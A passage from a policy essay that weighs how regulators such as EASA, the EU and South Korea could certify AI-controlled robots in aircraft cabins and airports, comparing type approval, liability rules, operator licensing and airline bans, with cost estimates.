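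These results are useful for designing AI tools for aviation staff, but a regulator can learn little from them about passengers. About 81% of the respondents were men, 76% worked directly with AI, and all had chosen to take part. None of the eight cases involved a robot that touches people. Berlenga says the survey covered the ethics of AI as a tool, not as a moral agent. That is a reasonable choice for certification, but it leaves open how a robot should choose between respecting a passenger's refusal and helping other people escape.

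EASA planned a survey of the general public for 2026. According to money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* (2026), the agency wants to learn how far people accept AI that recommends or decides, and whether they think a human operator must always be able to intervene. A question about unwanted touch would be valuable to add.

### Whether the cabin robot would be covered

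The proposal was still unfinished when EASA held its annual AI conference in September 2026. The public comment period had closed in March, and EASA had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The first proposal sets general standards, and a second will apply them to particular areas of aviation. Until the second takes effect, a maker can use the framework to prepare an application but cannot get a cabin robot approved under it.

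The planned rules are broad enough to include the robot. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets the terms for the rulemaking, lists the regulations on aircraft design, air operations, aerodromes and ground handling among those EASA intends to amend. An airline's robot could therefore be covered as equipment or as part of the airline's operations, and cargo robots like Japan Airlines' would come under the ground handling rules in Europe. It is less clear whether the rules would cover a passenger's own robot, because the passenger is not applying for any aviation approval.

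The robot's level depends on how the airline uses it. If a flight attendant watched it and could stop it, it would probably be at Level 2. If it worked alone at the back of the cabin, it would be closer to Level 3, which the first proposal doesn't cover. In June 2026, EASA published a draft of its third concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3 and to systems that people supervise remotely or not at all (EASA, 2026). EASA accepted comments on the draft until 12 August.

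Approval also depends on how serious a failure could be. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale that it would at first limit how critical an AI system may be and would not let safety-related systems learn while in service (*Navigating the Runway*). *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on the drone website 120magl, lists systems whose failure could be catastrophic among the exclusions. A robot that greets passengers and gives directions during boarding should fall within these limits. Under Rule 3, the same robot might exceed them, because its failure in the aisle during an evacuation could contribute to many deaths. The maker could apply for boarding first and leave out evacuations, as in the staged permissions described earlier.

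Approval may also be a long way off. Andrew Mitchell of the flying school FTE Jerez told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, opposes giving today's AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. But its argument is mainly about cockpits, air traffic control and maintenance. A robot with a small rule-based governor and an arm that the crew can lock is a different and probably easier case, at least during boarding.

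The US has no comparable ethics assessment. The FAA's 2024 roadmap deals with assuring the safety of AI. The agency's staff could follow the European work closely because the FAA belonged to the group that helped draft the proposal.

### Routes for robots on the ground

Different laws apply to a robot that never boards an aircraft, even if it works in an airport terminal. The schemes below already apply to robots on the ground or soon will.

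| Scheme | Position in December 2026 | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Physical safety, and stress from working with machines |
| EU AI Act | Applies in part | A few kinds of conduct, and the developer's process |
| ISO 13482 | 2014 edition available, new edition awaited | Physical safety |
| ISO 25785-1 | Not yet published | Physical safety |
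| South Korea's certification of outdoor robots | Since November 2023 | Physical safety and behaviour in traffic |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Voluntary | Mainly the developer's process |

The Machinery Regulation would probably apply to a portable cabin robot too. It exempts aeronautical products only to the extent that aviation law covers the same requirements, and a robot that an airline carries aboard may not count as an aeronautical product. The maker could then need both permission for the robot to be used on the aircraft and a CE mark, which is the maker's declaration that the robot meets EU product law.

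For most machines, the manufacturer can assess compliance itself. The regulation requires an independent body to do so when a system with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning performs a safety function. It is unclear whether this term covers only systems that continue to learn or also trained models that no longer change, such as the cabin robot's consent detector. If it covers both, and detecting consent counts as a safety function, an independent body must assess the detector. Otherwise, the detector is exempt from this requirement.

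That may depend on a less prominent requirement, which obliges makers to prevent both hazardous contact with moving parts and the psychological stress that interacting with a machine may cause. The fear of a passenger held by a robot is a fairly clear example of such stress. The regulation also requires makers to record data about the decisions of software-based safety systems and keep it for a year. These records would be a useful start on an ethical black box, though a maker could argue that a refusal is not a safety decision.

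The regulation is arriving before the technical standards that would show makers how to comply. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarises a guide that reviewed five ISO texts relevant to humanoid and legged robots and found that none had been published. ISO 25785-1 will cover industrial robots that must actively keep their balance, such as those on two legs, but has no announced publication date. The new edition of ISO 13482, for service robots, was awaiting final approval. According to the guide, a robot's duties depend on its use, whereas the American airlines define the machines they ban by appearance.

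Research has a similar emphasis. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most of the work concerned physical safety, with less on standards and on social and ethical questions.

### What the AI Act still requires of robots

Legislators have postponed or narrowed much of what would affect robots in the AI Act, which might seem the obvious place for ethical requirements. The act divides AI by risk and places its heaviest duties, such as risk management, data governance and human oversight, on high-risk systems. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the act's list and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The amendments also removed AI in machinery from the direct scope of the high-risk rules, as Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters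 Into Force Today* (2026) reports.

The second change was long disputed. According to *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026), the European Parliament wanted to exempt AI in machinery, toys, connected devices and medical devices, because these products already had their own safety laws and a second set of duties would be costly. That argument is fair for braking or electrical safety, but less convincing for conduct, which product safety laws barely cover.

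Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). A terminal robot that begins each message with "airport robot" would comply, and an inspector could check this quickly. China's proposed standard would require something similar.

Users of emotion recognition must also tell people that it is being used on them, and the act has banned the technology in workplaces since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. A robot that detects distress by inferring fear from a passenger's face would probably count as an emotion recognition system, which is on the act's stand-alone high-risk list. If it also read flight attendants' faces, it would need to qualify for the medical or safety exception. A force sensor that opens the robot's hand when somebody pulls away would avoid these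 rules, because it doesn't infer what the person feels.

### South Korea's pavements and IEEE's ethics mark

South Korea already certifies autonomous robots for use among the public. Since November 2023, delivery and patrol robots that pass a safety certification may use pavements, where traffic law treats them much like pedestrians. The scheme covers robots that weigh up to 500 kilograms and travel at up to 15 kilometres per hour. The tests include checks that the robot stays within its permitted area and uses pedestrian crossings properly. Operators must also have insurance.

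This scheme comes closer to certifying conduct than a battery test does, because the robot has to behave correctly towards other people in traffic. But its rules come from traffic law and don't cover consent or unfair treatment. Still, the scheme shows how a legislature can fit robots into an existing legal category and then decide what evidence to require before they qualify. An aviation authority could similarly create a category of cabin robots, with duties suited to a crew tool and a separate test of how they treat passengers.

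IEEE CertifAIEd is a voluntary mark for AI products from the IEEE, which also publishes the IEEE 7000 design standard. Assessors use ethical criteria covering transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, and rely largely on the developer's documents and other evidence. The criteria could expose poor records or a failure to consider disabled users, but a mark based on them would not show that a robot lets go of a passenger's arm. The mark would be most useful as part of an application to an authority that also tests the robot.

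### A possible division of work

No existing body could do the whole job well, so it makes sense to divide it.

| Task | Who would do it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Settle contested values | Government or legislature, after public consultation | Whether a refusal outweighs a blocked aisle |
| Approve the type of controller | EASA or the FAA | Checking the governor and the lock on the arm |
| Register each robot | The same agency | Listing its serial number, keys and approved software |
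| Set the operating conditions | The airline, with its supervising authority's consent | Boarding only, with a crew member within sight |
| Investigate complaints | A body independent of the maker and airline | Listening to the clip of a disputed refusal |

The first task should not fall to the engineers who inspect the controller, because they have no special authority over such choices. The airline's part matters because one controller may suit a wide-bodied aircraft but be a nuisance on a small one. The airline would also decide where to stow the robot for take-off and landing, and how to replace its help if the check at the gate fails. It should not be able to loosen a condition of the type approval, such as how long an agreement to touch lasts.

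EASA charges applicants for certification work, but the FAA generally does not charge domestic manufacturers. Germany's proposed fees for self-driving cars give a rough guide to the cost, with a maximum of €89,240 for up to 900 hours of official time, or about €99 an hour. If approving the cabin robot took the same 900 hours, plus one official's time for the 10,000 hours needed to stage 300,000 encounters, the total would be about €1.08 million, before paying for volunteers or mock-up cabins. That is about €2,160 per robot for a maker with 500 robots, or €108,000 per robot for a maker with ten.

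Fees on that scale could leave the market to a few large companies. The authority could reduce them by letting a program check most of the recordings, or by accepting a mechanical lock that needs much less testing than a trained controller. Public money could fund shared mock-up cabins and test passengers, since the scenarios would be useful for every maker's robot. Airlines could pay an annual fee for each registered robot to fund the register and the investigation of complaints.

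Expertise may be harder to obtain than money. EASA's conference paper advises aviation authorities to form groups that cover safety, operations, certification, data, cybersecurity, law and human factors. For a cabin robot, they would also need people who know about disability and consent. Much of the technical knowledge is in industry. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* lists the FAA, Amazon, Thales, CAE and Boeing among the members of the European drafting group.

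Industry experts can help write workable rules, but a regulator that cannot check their work depends on them too heavily. The FAA lets approved employees of manufacturers make many certification findings on its behalf. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, investigators criticised the agency's oversight of this system, and Congress tightened that oversight in 2020. A cabin robot poses a smaller danger, but its regulator would still need at least a few people who can read the governor's code and design tests without the maker's help.

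### Banning robots or making somebody pay

Certification needs to be better than simpler alternatives, such as the airlines' bans. These bans are cheap, easy to enforce and reasonable while few passengers need a robot in the cabin. They prevent every kind of misconduct without anyone having to define it. As robots become useful, bans will do more harm, mainly to disabled and older passengers who would otherwise travel more independently. A narrower ban could allow robots that only speak and have no arm. This would remove the risk of unwanted holding and the need for most of the expensive tests, but it would also rule out the guiding hand that some blind passengers want.

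Strict liability instead lets the robot fly and makes the company pay for harm, even if nobody can prove carelessness. This gives the people who know most about the robot a reason to make it safe, and the authority doesn't have to predict every failure. It should work well for fires and serious injuries. Airlines already have a form of it on most international flights. The Montreal Convention makes them liable for bodily injury in an accident on board, without proof of fault up to roughly $200,000 per passenger.

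A passenger gently held by a robot against her will may have no bodily injury. US courts do not award damages under the convention for purely mental harm. In 2022 the EU's highest court allowed damages for psychological injury alone, but only if it is serious enough to need medical treatment. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, cover software and medically recognised psychological harm, but probably not a few minutes of fear and humiliation.

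Even if the law provided compensation, the amounts might be too small to change a company's behaviour. Suppose an airline's fleet of 500 robots takes hold of one unwilling passenger a day, and each passenger receives €500. The airline would pay €182,500 a year, or €365 per robot. If the robots saved it more than that, it could pay and keep using them. Liability therefore works well alongside certification for physical harm, but it is a poor substitute for certification when the harm is to someone's dignity.

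### Licensing the airline or rewarding a certificate

An authority could also license the operator instead of approving the robot. Many failures come from how people use a machine, such as sending it down the aisle during turbulence or relying on it to replace staff. Airlines already hold operating certificates that can be revoked, and inspectors already visit them. The authority could require training, enough crew and a way for passengers to complain, and it could do so much sooner than it could set up a new system of type approval. But an airline would be unlikely to find the missing crew-order check in the faulty controller, and if ten airlines bought the same robot, each would have to look for the same fault. Licensing therefore works best for controlling how airlines use the robot, while an inspection of the controller is the better way to find faults that every copy shares.

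Matthew Scherer, an American legal scholar, proposed a compromise in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). A public agency with specialist staff would certify AI systems, but companies could sell uncertified ones. If a certified system caused harm, the victim would have to prove negligence. For an uncertified system, the companies involved would be strictly liable, and the victim could recover the full amount from any of them. This would give companies a financial reason to seek certification but still let them sell unusual products without waiting for the agency.

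Scherer's plan is attractive for robots in shops, hotels and homes, where nobody controls which machines enter. It also lets small makers sell robots if they can't afford an inspection but can buy insurance. In an aircraft cabin it has two weaknesses. Reduced liability gives makers little reason to seek certification where courts barely compensate the harm, and a passenger hurt by a certified robot would have to prove negligence in software that she can't examine. The law could ease the second problem by giving her the robot's records and by denying reduced liability to any maker that had hidden a fault from the inspector.

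Without any change in liability law, airlines could also reward certification by exempting certified robots from their bans, since they control access to their cabins. This would give makers a strong reason to submit to inspection. An airline could start with voice guidance on a few routes. But the exemption would be a private arrangement that the airline could withdraw at any time, and a disabled passenger would still need a public authority to decide whether her own robot had a right to board.
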